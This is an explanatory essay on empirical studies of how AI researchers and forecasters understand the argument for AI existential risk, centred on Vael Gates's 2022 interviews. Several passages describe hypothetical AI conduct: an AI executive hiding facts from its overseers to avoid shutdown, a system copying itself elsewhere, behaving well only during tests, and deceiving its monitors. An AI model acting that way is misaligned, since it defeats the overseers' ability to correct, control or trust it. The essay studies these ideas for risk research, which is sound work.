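# How AI researchers and forecasters understand the argument for AI existential risk: the empirical studies

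## The risk argument, and how misunderstanding differs from disagreement

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI researchers disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers it effectively zero. Such a wide gap between people with similar training suggests that some of them may have misunderstood the question. Since 2016, several research groups have presented the main argument for the risk to AI researchers and professional forecasters and recorded their responses. The results are evidence about how much of the disagreement comes from either side misunderstanding the argument, and how much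 would remain if everyone understood it.

### The argument step by step

The core of the risk argument is that a highly capable AI whose objective differs from what people want would pursue that objective in ways that could be catastrophic. The short version used in surveys comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and the author of a leading AI textbook. He wrote it in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment in a debate on the website Edge.org. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, cut the comment to a short passage, referred to here as Russell's statement, and showed it to a larger group of researchers in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

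Russell begins by setting consciousness aside. What worries him is skill at making decisions, and he measures the quality of a decision by its expected utility. In symbols, a system with utility function U rates an action a at

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The system takes the value of each outcome, weights it by how probable the action makes it, and adds up. A better decision-maker predicts outcomes more accurately and searches through more actions, so it finds actions with a higher EU. Nothing in the formula checks U itself. People find it very hard to write down what they value, so U may fail to match it, and then a more capable system is simply better at reaching the wrong thing. The difficulty of getting the match right is the alignment problem.

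A system can do almost any task better if it keeps running and has more computing power and materials. When a capable system compares plans, it will therefore tend to favor those in which it stays switched on and gains resources, even if nobody put these goals into its objective. Russell is explicit that the system would not value these things for their own sake. They are instrumental incentives, and the literature usually calls the idea instrumental convergence. Field defines it as a tendency of intelligent agents, while *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, more cautiously calls it a "hypothesized" tendency. Russell says only that there "may" be a mismatch of values, but he writes without qualification that any sufficiently capable system "will prefer" to preserve itself and acquire resources. A reader can understand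 this claim and still think it too strong.

Russell then explains why a small omission in the objective could do great damage. If a system optimizes n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values.

For example, a hospital might give a planning system 100 nurse-hours a day to divide among operations (x), outpatient appointments (y) and sitting with dying patients (z), so that x + y + z = 100. The system's score counts only operations and appointments, so n is 3 and k is 2. Every hour moved from z to x or y raises the score a little, so the highest-scoring plan has z = 0. The system cuts the bedside hours because they earn no points, not out of hostility to the patients. A mediocre planner might leave a few of those hours in place because it did not search thoroughly enough, while a better one would remove them. A human manager with the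 same instructions would probably keep some, because she knows they matter even though the score leaves them out.

The short article *Edge instantiation* gives the example of a system that maximizes the number of smiles, where the best solution also makes each smile as small as possible. The highest-scoring solution tends systematically to sit at an edge of the range of possible solutions, where people are least likely to have looked, so the bad result is more than an unlucky reading of an ambiguous word. Russell's qualifier "often" still matters, because the push to extremes happens when the forgotten variable competes with the counted ones for something scarce. If the bedside hours came from volunteers who could do nothing else, the planner would gain nothing by cutting them.

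### Premises that the short version leaves out

Russell's statement stops well short of an existential catastrophe. Its worst outcome is a solution that "may be highly undesirable", which is also true of the hospital. The survey excerpt ends just before the sentence in which Russell writes that a highly capable decision-maker connected to the internet, and through it to most of the world's infrastructure, could affect humanity irreversibly. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* (2017) opens with an even shorter summary, a single sentence about high-quality decisions and imperfectly shared values that doesn't mention self-preservation or extreme values. A reader has to supply at least three more premises to get from any of these to extinction.

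The risk argument depends on someone building such systems. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in several questions tells respondents to assume that it will exist. Many researchers have doubted that it will. One of Field's respondents wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Someone who believes that can accept every step of Russell's reasoning about what would happen if such systems were built, and still not worry about it.

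The mismatch also has to go uncorrected. Engineers test systems before release and monitor them afterwards, and the hospital would presumably hear from the families within a week. Instrumental incentives bear directly on this premise, because a system that does better by staying switched on also does better when nobody notices the fault. But a system might have that incentive and be bad at acting on it, in which case its makers would catch it and be warned while their systems were still weak. It therefore matters a good deal whether such a warning comes before systems become good at hiding their faults, and Russell's statement doesn't address this.

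Finally, the harm has to be permanent. Rosenberg and colleagues define existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not count. A person can therefore think AI is extremely dangerous and still give existential catastrophe a tiny probability in a survey.

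Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI splits the risk argument into numbered premises so that readers can put a probability on each. Two people who understand the argument equally well can still reach very different estimates. For example, the argument might have four premises: people build the systems, the objectives are mismatched, nobody corrects them in time, and the harm is permanent. Someone who gives each premise 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone who gives each 30% arrives at 0.8%. Their answers differ by a factor of about fifty, though their probabilities for each premise differ by less than a factor of three.

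### Each side says the other has misunderstood

The Edge debate opened with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had worked on face recognition. Lanier called the fear of machines taking over a mythology, a religious story told in technical terms, with its own end of days and supreme being. He thought it confused the public and hurt the field, because big promises lead to disappointment and then to funding cuts. Most of these criticisms concern the fear's origins and effects, and all of them could be true even if the argument for AI risk were sound.

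Lanier gets closer to addressing a premise with a thought experiment about cheap assassination drones that anyone can print. He argues that the harm comes from the drones, whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm send them out, and that worrying about the algorithm distracts from them. This is a substantive claim, and a defender of the risk argument would deny it, arguing that a highly capable system could find its own means of acting on the world.

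Russell responded to the skeptics' charge of confusion with a similar charge against them, in a comment on the same web page in 2014. He complained that many of the contributors were attacking weak arguments, such as crude extrapolation from the growth of computing power or machines that spontaneously turn conscious and evil, and ignoring the stronger ones. Two years later, AI Impacts turned the skeptics' charge into a survey question, asking how far people's concerns about AI risk are due to misunderstandings of AI research.

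People worried about AI risk also continue to suggest that skeptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. Field proposes that skepticism among AI experts may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises, and quotes Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar suggestion in July 2023 about a forecasting tournament whose participants had failed to persuade one another. In a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, he wrote that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was probably not enough.

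People use "misunderstanding" loosely. Field asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans, and another named the habit of ruling catastrophe out as impossible. Each would call the other confused, but neither answer shows that its writer misunderstands the argument, and they may just disagree. A different respondent picked the idea that machines will develop consciousness and set out to eliminate people, as in the movies. Russell would agree that this is a mistake. Either side can make it, since a frightened layman may believe the movie version and a dismissive researcher may assume that worried people believe it.

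### Telling the two apart

Below, "misunderstanding" means accepting or rejecting a claim the argument does not make, or lacking a concept it depends on. Real disagreement means that both sides can state a premise correctly but differ on whether it is true or how probable it is.

The same sentence can come from either. Field asked people how far they agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Someone may agree because it has never occurred to them that a capable system could foresee the switch and plan around it. That person lacks the concept of instrumental incentives. Someone else may have thought about exactly this and concluded that engineers will keep the switch working. Both tick the same box. To separate them a study needs something besides the rating, and there are four signs to look for:

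1. A person attributes to the argument a claim that it does not make.
2. A correct explanation changes the person's view, and the change lasts.
3. The difference survives long exposure to the other side.
4. The two sides can locate their difference at a named premise.

The first two point to misunderstanding and the last two to real disagreement, but none of them is conclusive. An interviewee may give way out of politeness, so it matters whether they still hold the new view months later. Even a lasting change might be due more to a likable interviewer than to a cleared-up confusion. People can also sit through weeks of discussion without taking any of it in, so long exposure is much stronger evidence of real disagreement when participants can also summarize the opposing case in terms its holders accept. And the premise someone names may be a rationalization they settled on after deciding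 that the conclusion is absurd.

Respondents can agree with the argument without understanding it. They may call Russell's problem important because of a film, or because the passage looks like a familiar complaint about badly specified software. AI Impacts attached three questions to the statement: how important the problem is, how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. A person could answer all three without being able to explain why a system would resist being switched off. Rejecting the argument doesn't prove confusion either, since someone may be able to recite it in full and think that one step is false.

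### Who the studies asked

Most of the respondents are machine-learning researchers who publish at large conferences such as NeurIPS. They know how present systems work, but many have had no professional reason to read about existential catastrophe. AI safety specialists have read about it, but some chose the work because the risk argument had already convinced them, so their concern can't simply be attributed to what they know. Superforecasters are generalists who have forecast world events accurately over short periods. They are practiced at handling probabilities, though nobody has yet been able to score their forecasts to 2100.

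AI Impacts first surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and has repeated the survey since. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted work to one of two big machine-learning conferences, and discussed the argument with each of them. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Alexander wrote about. In it, superforecasters and domain experts forecast several dangers to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, measured familiarity with safety concepts as well as opinions.

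In April and May 2023, the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 participants for eight weeks. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of eleven domain experts. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism community, where AI risk is a prominent cause. The groups therefore differed in profession and social circle as well as in their estimates of the risk.

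## Interviews with 97 AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates took them through two steps of the risk argument, listened to their objections and often argued back. Unlike a tick-box survey, the interviews let Gates ask why people disagreed, so the transcripts record their reasons as well as their verdicts.

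### Who took part

According to *Interviews*, a page on the study's website, Gates drew 92 people at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and added 5 whom others had recommended. Gates emailed them cold, paid them and spoke to each on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. In a Stanford talk that June, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, Gates (2022) said the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so as not to bias the sample. That helps, but researchers who found it silly to discuss the future of their field could still ignore the invitation.

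The researchers who agreed to be interviewed were mostly early in their careers, with a median age of about 30. Thirty-eight were PhD students and three were full professors. Eighty-seven were men, and 57 worked in the United States. Gates thought this was about what one would expect given who works in the field. So "AI researchers" here are mostly people who run experiments and write papers, and include few of the senior figures who argue about AI risk in public.

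### What Gates asked

Gates first asked the researchers what excited and worried them about AI, then what the world might look like in fifty years or more. Most had never thought that far ahead. Gates then asked three core questions, in roughly the same order in each interview.

The first question was whether general AI would ever arrive, and when. Gates recalled the ten years since AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and asked whether the money and talent going into the field would eventually produce a system that could do the work of a chief executive or a scientist. Gates called such systems artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term that is close to AI Impacts' HLMI but doesn't require the machines to be cheaper than people.

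To introduce the alignment problem, Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody is good at turning goals like these into mathematics that a system can optimize, and Gates suggested that this might stay true. Gates then asked whether the researchers agreed that very intelligent systems will not "optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this failure is dangerous.

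In the next part of the story, the AI executive needs human approval for its big plans, and the humans want a one-page memo. It notices that they shut it down when the memo contains certain facts. It leaves those facts out because it can't earn a profit while switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Gates then asked what the researchers thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure they are "not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals", and that this is also dangerous.

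Each of the last two questions combines a prediction with a judgment that the result is dangerous, so a yes or no can't express the view of someone who accepts only the prediction. When Gates tried the shutdown question on the Stanford audience, one person typed, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." "Dangerous" is also a much weaker claim than existential catastrophe, so a researcher could accept both arguments and still think extinction absurd. And the word "exactly" sets a standard that almost any engineered system would miss, so some people will agree easily, while others will reply that exactness doesn't matter.

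### Turning transcripts into numbers

The team's launch announcement, *“AI Risk Discussions” website*, credits Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang with tagging the transcripts and Maheen Shermohammed with the quantitative analysis. Huang labeled each answer with short tags for the view and the reasons given, and Gates helped and made some corrections. Huang and Gates based the tags on common themes in the material. They did not tag blind, and nobody systematically checked the whole set afterwards. The team describes the process as somewhat haphazard.

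One person could also receive contradictory tags, because people hedge, and sometimes change their minds, over the course of an hour. This happened a lot:

| Claim | Responded | Agreed at some point | Disagreed at some point | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI will come | 96 | 73 | 30 | 9 |
| The alignment argument is valid | 95 | 55 | 58 | at least 18 |
| The instrumental incentives argument is valid | 91 | 55 | 51 | at least 15 |

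The minimums in the last column are calculated from the other columns. On the alignment problem, the two groups add up to 113 (55 + 58), but only 95 people responded, so at least 18 must be in both.

When comparing groups, Shermohammed counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. By that rule, 58% of those who responded accepted the alignment argument and 60% accepted the instrumental incentives argument. If anyone who ever called an argument invalid were instead counted as rejecting it, acceptance would be at most 39% and 44%. The interviews don't show whether most of these researchers accepted the arguments, because the answer depends on a reasonable choice about how to count.

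Some of the people in both groups may have been persuaded for good, and some may have been polite, a possibility Gates took seriously. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), a post that released the first eleven transcripts, Gates compared the interviews to therapy and suggested that the relationship between two people affects how open they are, apart from how good the arguments are. Gates also thought it helped to come across as friendly and to have a Stanford position. A rule that counts any concession as acceptance will include polite ones, even those the person took back ten minutes later. Gates emailed most of the interviewees months after the interviews to ask whether the conversation had had a lasting effect.

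### Whether general AI will come

Among the 73 people who said at some point that general AI would arrive, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. These figures add up to more than 100% because several people gave more than one answer. Twenty-one people said only that it would never happen. Another nine said never but also gave a date. The team checked four of these nine transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation, which suggests that the discussion had changed their views.

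The most common reason for answering "never" was that people couldn't see it happening from current progress. Others thought that a machine would need a body, or that researchers would first have to fully understand how the brain works. Some believed that human biology or creativity has something nobody could build, and found it strange that people could make anything smarter than themselves. Gates would answer that evolution had already produced human intelligence, and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution.

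Most of this is real disagreement with the premise that somebody will build such systems. But the team found that some interviewees were unaware of how far AI had already come, so a few of those who couldn't see it happening may have lacked facts about the technology, even if they followed the argument. The people who said "never" were also more likely to reject both of the arguments that came next. This is odd, because those arguments are about how highly intelligent systems would behave if they existed, and someone can accept them while believing that such systems will never be built. Perhaps these interviewees took the questions to be about the actual future and answered that there was nothing to worry about, or perhaps they found the whole subject far-fetched. Either way, some of the "invalid" answers to the later questions probably reflect doubt that such systems will ever exist.

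The date of the interviews matters most here. Gates finished them shortly before several new models came out in April and May 2022, including PaLM, a large language model, and Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. In June, Gates told the Stanford audience that there was now more evidence that simply making deep-learning systems bigger would work. ChatGPT came out that November. "I can't see it from current progress" was a judgment about early 2022, and a researcher could have dropped it since then without learning anything new about alignment or instrumental incentives.

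### Objections to the alignment argument

Gates reported that many researchers accepted the alignment argument partly because they saw similar problems in the systems they worked with. About 76% of the sample had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 people who called the argument valid, 30 had not heard of alignment. Those who knew the term accepted the argument slightly more often. This is weak support for Field's suggestion that skepticism comes from not knowing the literature, since one would expect a bigger gap if unfamiliarity explained most of the rejection. However, having heard of alignment shows little familiarity with the literature, and Gates doubted that everyone who had heard the term could have defined it.

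Five objections came up often. They differ in whether the speaker has misread the argument or rejected one of its premises.

Some interviewees said that the objective wouldn't be designed badly enough to cause trouble. They can state the premise about mismatched objectives and think it false, so they really do disagree with the argument. So do those who replied that perfect alignment isn't needed. They accept that a system will miss its target by some amount but deny that the miss has to be dangerous. A defender of the argument would point to cases like the hospital planner, where leaving one thing out of the score drives that thing to zero. The objector can reply that most omissions don't have this effect.

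A third group pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. They argued that people disagree with each other and with their employers, and society copes, so misaligned AI should do no more damage than misaligned people. Gates replied that most humans have little power compared with what a very advanced AI might have, and that humans share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI's values could be far stranger. An objector who has such a powerful system in mind and still thinks the harm would be limited disagrees with Gates about how bad things could get. But an objector who is picturing something like a difficult colleague is responding to an argument about a much weaker system. The script may have encouraged that picture, because its example of a highly intelligent system was a chief executive, and companies often survive bad chief executives.

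Some researchers objected that developers will test systems before releasing them. The standard reply is that a capable system with a reason to avoid being shut down would also have a reason to behave well during tests. Gates didn't raise this point until the next question, so it would be unfair to count the objection as confusion. It was a sensible engineer's answer to the argument as the researchers had heard it so far.

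The remaining researchers expected the problem to be solved in the normal course of AI development. Gates called this "a point of confusion for me". A researcher might say this after thinking hard about why ordinary debugging could fail, or without having thought about it at all. The tag also covered a very mixed set of remarks that can't be sorted.

The answers also varied by research area, but the groups are small. Among people whose Google Scholar profile or website put them in computer vision, 57% never called the alignment argument valid, against 18% of those in safety and related work. These percentages can change a lot depending on how people are classified. The share of deep-learning researchers who never accepted the argument was 55% when the team classified people by what they said in the interview, which gave a group of ten, and 35% when it used their profiles, which gave a group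 of about 25.

### Objections to instrumental incentives

In the Stanford talk, Gates said that researchers had been "much less agreeable" about instrumental incentives than about the earlier questions. The final tags don't support this. Fifty-five people accepted each argument at some point, and slightly fewer people rejected the one about incentives. Gates was drawing on 86 interviews, before the analysis was finished, and may have been remembering how hard people pushed back. The tags may also leave out something that a person in the conversation could hear.

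The two most common objections were that designers wouldn't choose a loss function that produced such incentives, and that there would be oversight. (A loss function is the formula that scores a system's errors in training, so here it serves as the system's objective.) The objection about loss functions is the most likely to reflect a misunderstanding, because almost any goal produces instrumental incentives, so choosing a nicer goal usually wouldn't remove them.

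But the same objection has a good version. Gates told the Stanford audience about research on systems that are uncertain what their goal is and so have a reason to keep asking people. A researcher who meant something like this understood the argument and thought clever design could solve the problem it describes, but would get the same tag as a researcher who had misunderstood the argument.

Researchers who relied on oversight by humans or other AIs were usually arguing that faults would be corrected. Gates replied that a system that reasons better than its overseers might deceive them. If the objector has considered deception, this looks like a real disagreement about how good the overseers will be compared with the system.

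Several less common objections are easier to place:

- People would be able to stop the machine physically. Gates pushed back that a system as intelligent as a person might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere first. An objector who hadn't thought of that was missing the central idea, though one who had could still bet on the people.
- Nobody would tell the AI that it can be shut down. This is almost certainly real disagreement, because there is no point in hiding the switch unless you already accept that knowing about it would change what the system does. Gates thought a capable system would work it out anyway.
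- AI will not become conscious. This is a plain misreading. Russell set consciousness aside at the start of his statement, and Gates tried to steer people away from the topic because the danger doesn't depend on it.
- It is too hard to predict how future systems will fail until they are closer. Gates had a good deal of sympathy for this one. It is mostly a view about when to start work, and people can hold it while accepting every step of the argument.

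Across both arguments, only the remark about consciousness is clearly a misunderstanding by itself. The responses about hiding the switch, trusting designers to get the objective right, and alignment not having to be perfect are mostly real disagreements. The rest, including the most common tags on both questions, could be either, depending on what the person went on to say.

### One researcher, both kinds of answer

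Eighty-three of the 97 researchers agreed to let the team share their transcripts. One of these, *Interview with cvgig* (2022), records a conversation in late March with an anonymous computational neuroscientist. It shows how hard the sorting can be even with a full transcript.

The interviewee gave reasons for rejecting the premise about general AI. They granted that AI was improving exponentially, but said that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", meaning that growth that will level off looks the same at first as growth that won't. They had seen how much work each small advance took, and thought progress might stop at any of the many steps remaining. When Gates brought up the surprising results from DeepMind and OpenAI, the interviewee agreed that these were extremely impressive but stayed skeptical. They put general AI more than 50 years away and wouldn't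 guess further. Gates and the interviewee understood each other, and more explanation would probably not have led them to agree.

In the exchange about the memo, the interviewee said that everything depended on the objective, and that it seemed "pretty ridiculous" to have an AI executive maximize profit instead of people's happiness. The complaint about the example is fair, but the argument doesn't depend on the AI maximizing profit. An AI whose objective was the staff's happiness would also fail if somebody switched it off, so it would have the same reason to leave worrying facts out of its memo. The interviewee then compared the problem to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a neural network give a wildly wrong answer.

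Gates said that this was a bit different from the argument, which concerns a system that plans well and ends up working against you. The interviewee replied that they had only meant to show how easily unintended behavior arises, and that with general AI it would be "much, much, much worse". So they had not confused the two as badly as it first seemed, and they ended up more worried about powerful AI than many people who fully understand the argument. But they never said in their own words why a system would resist being shut down.

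The researcher's agreement with the alignment argument was just as mixed. "I completely agree," they said, and began with something close to Russell's point that an optimizer is only as good as the objective someone writes for it. But they soon moved on to different concerns, saying that a society or a company could never agree on the objective and that corporations and governments already abuse people. Gates tried to bring the discussion back by saying that it might be hard to align an AI with even one person. The totals count an answer like this as "valid". Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the agreement about AI risk as well as some of the disagreement, and the tags don't separate those cases either.

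### Researchers who worry more about something else

Seventeen people said misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and eleven said AI was less dangerous than other large risks facing humanity. Seven said people would need to know what kind of general AI was coming before they could work on making it safe. These counts come from 29 people whose interviews happened to cover these topics. Gates didn't ask everyone to rank the dangers, so the counts don't show that 17% or 11% of researchers hold these views.

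Ranking another danger above AI does not answer the argument. Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 3% chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, but Ana puts the chance from nuclear war at 1% and Ben puts it at 10%. Ben will say that AI is less dangerous than other risks and Ana will not, even though they agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Russia invaded Ukraine in the middle of the interviews, which probably led more people to rank other dangers above AI. Gates thought that the invasion had influenced what people said about nuclear war and other threats.

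David Duvenaud, a deep-learning researcher who let Gates publish his transcript under his own name, had other fears about the future without rejecting the argument. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), he described his worries as fairly mainstream for people in AI safety, including the possibility of machines that make themselves more and more powerful. He also worried that ordinary institutions could lead to a "permanent North Korea-like dystopia, whether we make AI or not". He thought AI would make that kind of control easier and wondered why safety researchers didn't talk about it more. He had read several of the best-known writers on AI risk, so ignorance of the argument can't explain his emphasis on governments.

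Worry about misuse can hide a disagreement with the argument, though. A dictator can only misuse an AI that does roughly what he tells it. Some of the 17 may have put misuse first because they expected AI systems to be obedient, which would mean they doubted the premise about mismatched objectives. Others may only have thought that misuse would cause harm sooner.

### An interviewer with a view

Gates was not a neutral interviewer. When asked in the Stanford talk what worried them most, Gates said there was a very good possibility "that we'll die early from AGI". When the neuroscientist asked at the end what the interview was for, Gates mentioned being part of the AI alignment community. Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that supports machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, according to *Vael Gates*, a profile by the research organization FAR.AI. Someone who accepts the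 argument is in a good position to notice when others misunderstand it. But Gates rebutted objections to the argument much more often than weak reasons for accepting it, which probably made agreement look more common and more solid than it was.

Gates also judged which questions to ask each person. This had little effect on the core questions, since over 90 people responded to each. It matters more for the question of whether people would work on alignment themselves, which Gates tended to skip with those who had rejected the arguments or thought general AI would never come, to avoid frustrating them. Of the 55 people who answered it, 13 were potentially interested. That is about a quarter of those who answered and 13% of the whole sample, and the true share may lie somewhere between the two.

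The project's website had a similar double purpose. It has the transcripts, the analysis, a page on what readers can do, and a list of resources that draws on a test reported in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. The team wanted a site that people could forward to technical researchers. Its main feature is a guide by Lukas Trötzmüller, written with help from Gates, that tries to reproduce the experience of the interviews. Readers see an argument, say whether they agree, choose an objection and get a counterargument. In *AI Safety Arguments*, the post announcing the guide, Trötzmüller expressed reservations about the rigor of some of the reasoning. He and Gates also wondered whether giving people a few options and then a lot of text against the one they picked might make them hold their views more firmly.

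Trötzmüller had also interviewed 22 effective altruists, chosen because they doubted either the standard arguments for AI risk or the importance of working on it. AI risk is a familiar topic in that community, so their doubts are unlikely to come from not having heard the arguments. But because he selected for skepticism, the interviews can't be used to estimate how common such informed doubt is.

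### What readers made of the transcripts

After Gates posted the first eleven transcripts on a forum, a reader commented that people in AI safety tend to assume AI researchers haven't thought much about the risk arguments. The reader said the interviews showed that many researchers knew the arguments well and had more nuanced views than safety people gave them credit for, and that the safety community was being insular. Gates replied that most of the conference researchers had not thought much about a future 50 years away or heard of AI alignment, and that their arguments were generally less carefully worked out. Five of the eleven transcripts came from people Gates had picked individually, who had thought about alignment far more than usual.

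Gates had the better evidence, since those five make up nearly half of the first release but only about a twentieth of the full sample. Still, the commenter had a point about researchers who appear in public debates. These researchers are more likely to resemble the five, and it would be a mistake to assume that they are as new to the argument as a PhD student Gates cold-emailed.

Later interviewers have mostly asked about other things. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 conversations with safety experts and deliberately avoids the details of philosophical arguments. The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time among AI researchers in Silicon Valley and interviewed them off the record. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a conversation with her, writes that some of them think there is a chance their technology will kill everyone and are building it anyway. Nobody else can check Sun's interviews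 against a transcript, and she was not putting a fixed argument to a sample. Like Gates's interviews, though, her account suggests that accepting the danger may change very little about what a researcher does. The neuroscientist who thought general AI could go that badly wrong told Gates that they had their own interests and priorities, and that preventing it was "something to get to eventually".

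## Whether explaining the argument changed researchers' minds

If someone changes their view after hearing a correct explanation, and the change lasts for months, that is one sign that they had misunderstood something before. Gates has the best data on this, having written to most of the researchers again on 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews.

### The follow-up email

Gates sent the email to 86 of the 97 interviewees and asked them three yes-or-no questions. One was whether Gates could publish an anonymized transcript. The other 11 had agreed to that before their interviews, so Gates didn't email them. The other two questions were "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?"

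Of the 82 people who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) reported taking a new action at work. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2023) called both the response rate and the 51% surprisingly high.

The response rate was high enough that the result can't be explained by only the people who enjoyed the conversation writing back. If everyone who didn't reply or never got the email had answered no, 42 of 97, or 43%, would still have answered yes. But a yes doesn't show which belief changed, by how much or in which direction. A researcher who became more certain that the argument was wrong could truthfully answer yes, and so could one who had only learned that alignment is a field of research.

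Some respondents reported a lasting effect without having accepted the argument. Of the 47 who had called the alignment argument valid at some point in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the other 35. Gates's team took this as a sign that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting. People who accepted the argument may also have already believed something like it, so the interview had less to change. For the instrumental incentives argument, the share reporting a lasting effect was instead higher among those who had accepted it, at 54% compared with about 47% of the rest. With groups this small, both differences could easily be due to chance.

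### What a control group would have added

Several things besides a better understanding of the argument could have produced those 42 answers. The researchers were replying by name to someone who had paid them and talked with them for an hour, and some may have answered that way to be kind. Others may have learned how much AI could already do, which could make them take general AI more seriously without clearing up any confusion about the rest of the argument.

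PaLM and Gato also appeared between the interviews and the email. A researcher who had become more worried by July would have had to judge how much of the change came from a conversation in February and how much from the news in May, and people are not good at making that kind of judgment.

Gates had no comparison group and did not record researchers' probabilities before the conversation, so it is unclear how much of the 51% was due to the argument. If 30% of 80 similar researchers had reported a lasting effect on their beliefs after an hour discussing the future of peer review, much of the 51% would reflect what people say after any long and friendly conversation. A better design would ask everyone how likely they think each premise is, interview half of them in February, and ask everyone again in July before interviewing the other half. Both halves would have read the same news, so any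 difference between them in July would come from the interview. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded its forecasters' probabilities before and after eight weeks of debate, and those probabilities changed only a little.

### Changed minds and new actions

Gates had also asked some researchers during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything. Of the 58 who answered, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. The 41% figure is too high for the whole sample, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, and asked explicitly only in the later interviews.

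People who said they had changed their mind were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. Gates concluded that asking people whether they have changed their mind works as a quick test of whether a conversation has had an effect. The correlation is some evidence that people weren't saying yes just to be polite, since politeness might have worn off by July. But both answers are self-reports to the same interviewer, and an agreeable person might well say yes twice. Of the 19 people who said they had not changed their mind and later replied to the email, about seven still reported a lasting effect. Perhaps they found the argument more convincing over time, or perhaps they took "effect" to mean something weaker than a changed mind.

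The question about new actions is a stricter test. Nobody who had denied changing their mind reported a new action, but neither did anyone who had expressed an interest in alignment research. All 12 people who reported one had either said they wouldn't work on alignment or given no answer to that question. The lack of action among the interested people could be chance, since only 11 of them replied to the email. If each had the average 15% chance of acting, all 11 would do nothing about one time in six. Even so, saying at the end of an interview that they're interested seems to be a poor guide to what people do next. Gates also couldn't tell what most of the actions were.

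### Who becomes interested in alignment

Thirteen researchers were potentially interested in working on alignment, and three others were already doing so. Gates asked about interest in alignment work selectively, and more often in the later interviews.

Accepting the alignment argument made hardly any difference to whether researchers were interested in working on alignment. Among the 50 who responded on both points, 31% of those who rejected the argument were interested. Of those who accepted it, 24% were interested and another 8% already worked on alignment. The 31% is probably too high, because Gates would have chosen to ask the less frustrated of those who rejected the argument. Still, the reasons people gave had little to do with whether the argument was sound. Those who were interested wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't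 said that they had other priorities or the wrong skills, or that they would want to see examples of the problem in current systems first. Gates came to suspect that the researchers thought they were being asked whether they had room for a project close to their existing work.

Gates then tried to use what one can find out about a researcher beforehand to predict how a conversation about AI risk would go. This took more than 40 hours of comparing graphs and correlations. Gates found the full reasoning too messy to publish and released the conclusions with a shortened appendix.

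In this analysis, Gates counted researchers as sympathetic if they had called both arguments valid. Sympathetic researchers tended to be at higher-ranked universities (the correlation between sympathy and rank number, where 1 is best, was −0.37). They also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. Sympathy varied little with age or between universities and companies. Gates called the comparison of research areas chaotic and said most of it should not be trusted, but still used it to decide whom to approach. Reinforcement learning was near the top of the list and computer vision near the bottom.

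The university result may reflect a real link, but this analysis can't show that better-placed researchers understand the argument better. If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation that large only about twice in a thousand tries. But the result is one of roughly 370 correlations in a table that crosses about 30 facts about the researchers with 12 of their answers. Chance alone would put 18 or 19 of those below the usual 5% threshold, and in one version of the table 17 fell below it. Gates notes that the figures aren't corrected for multiple comparisons.

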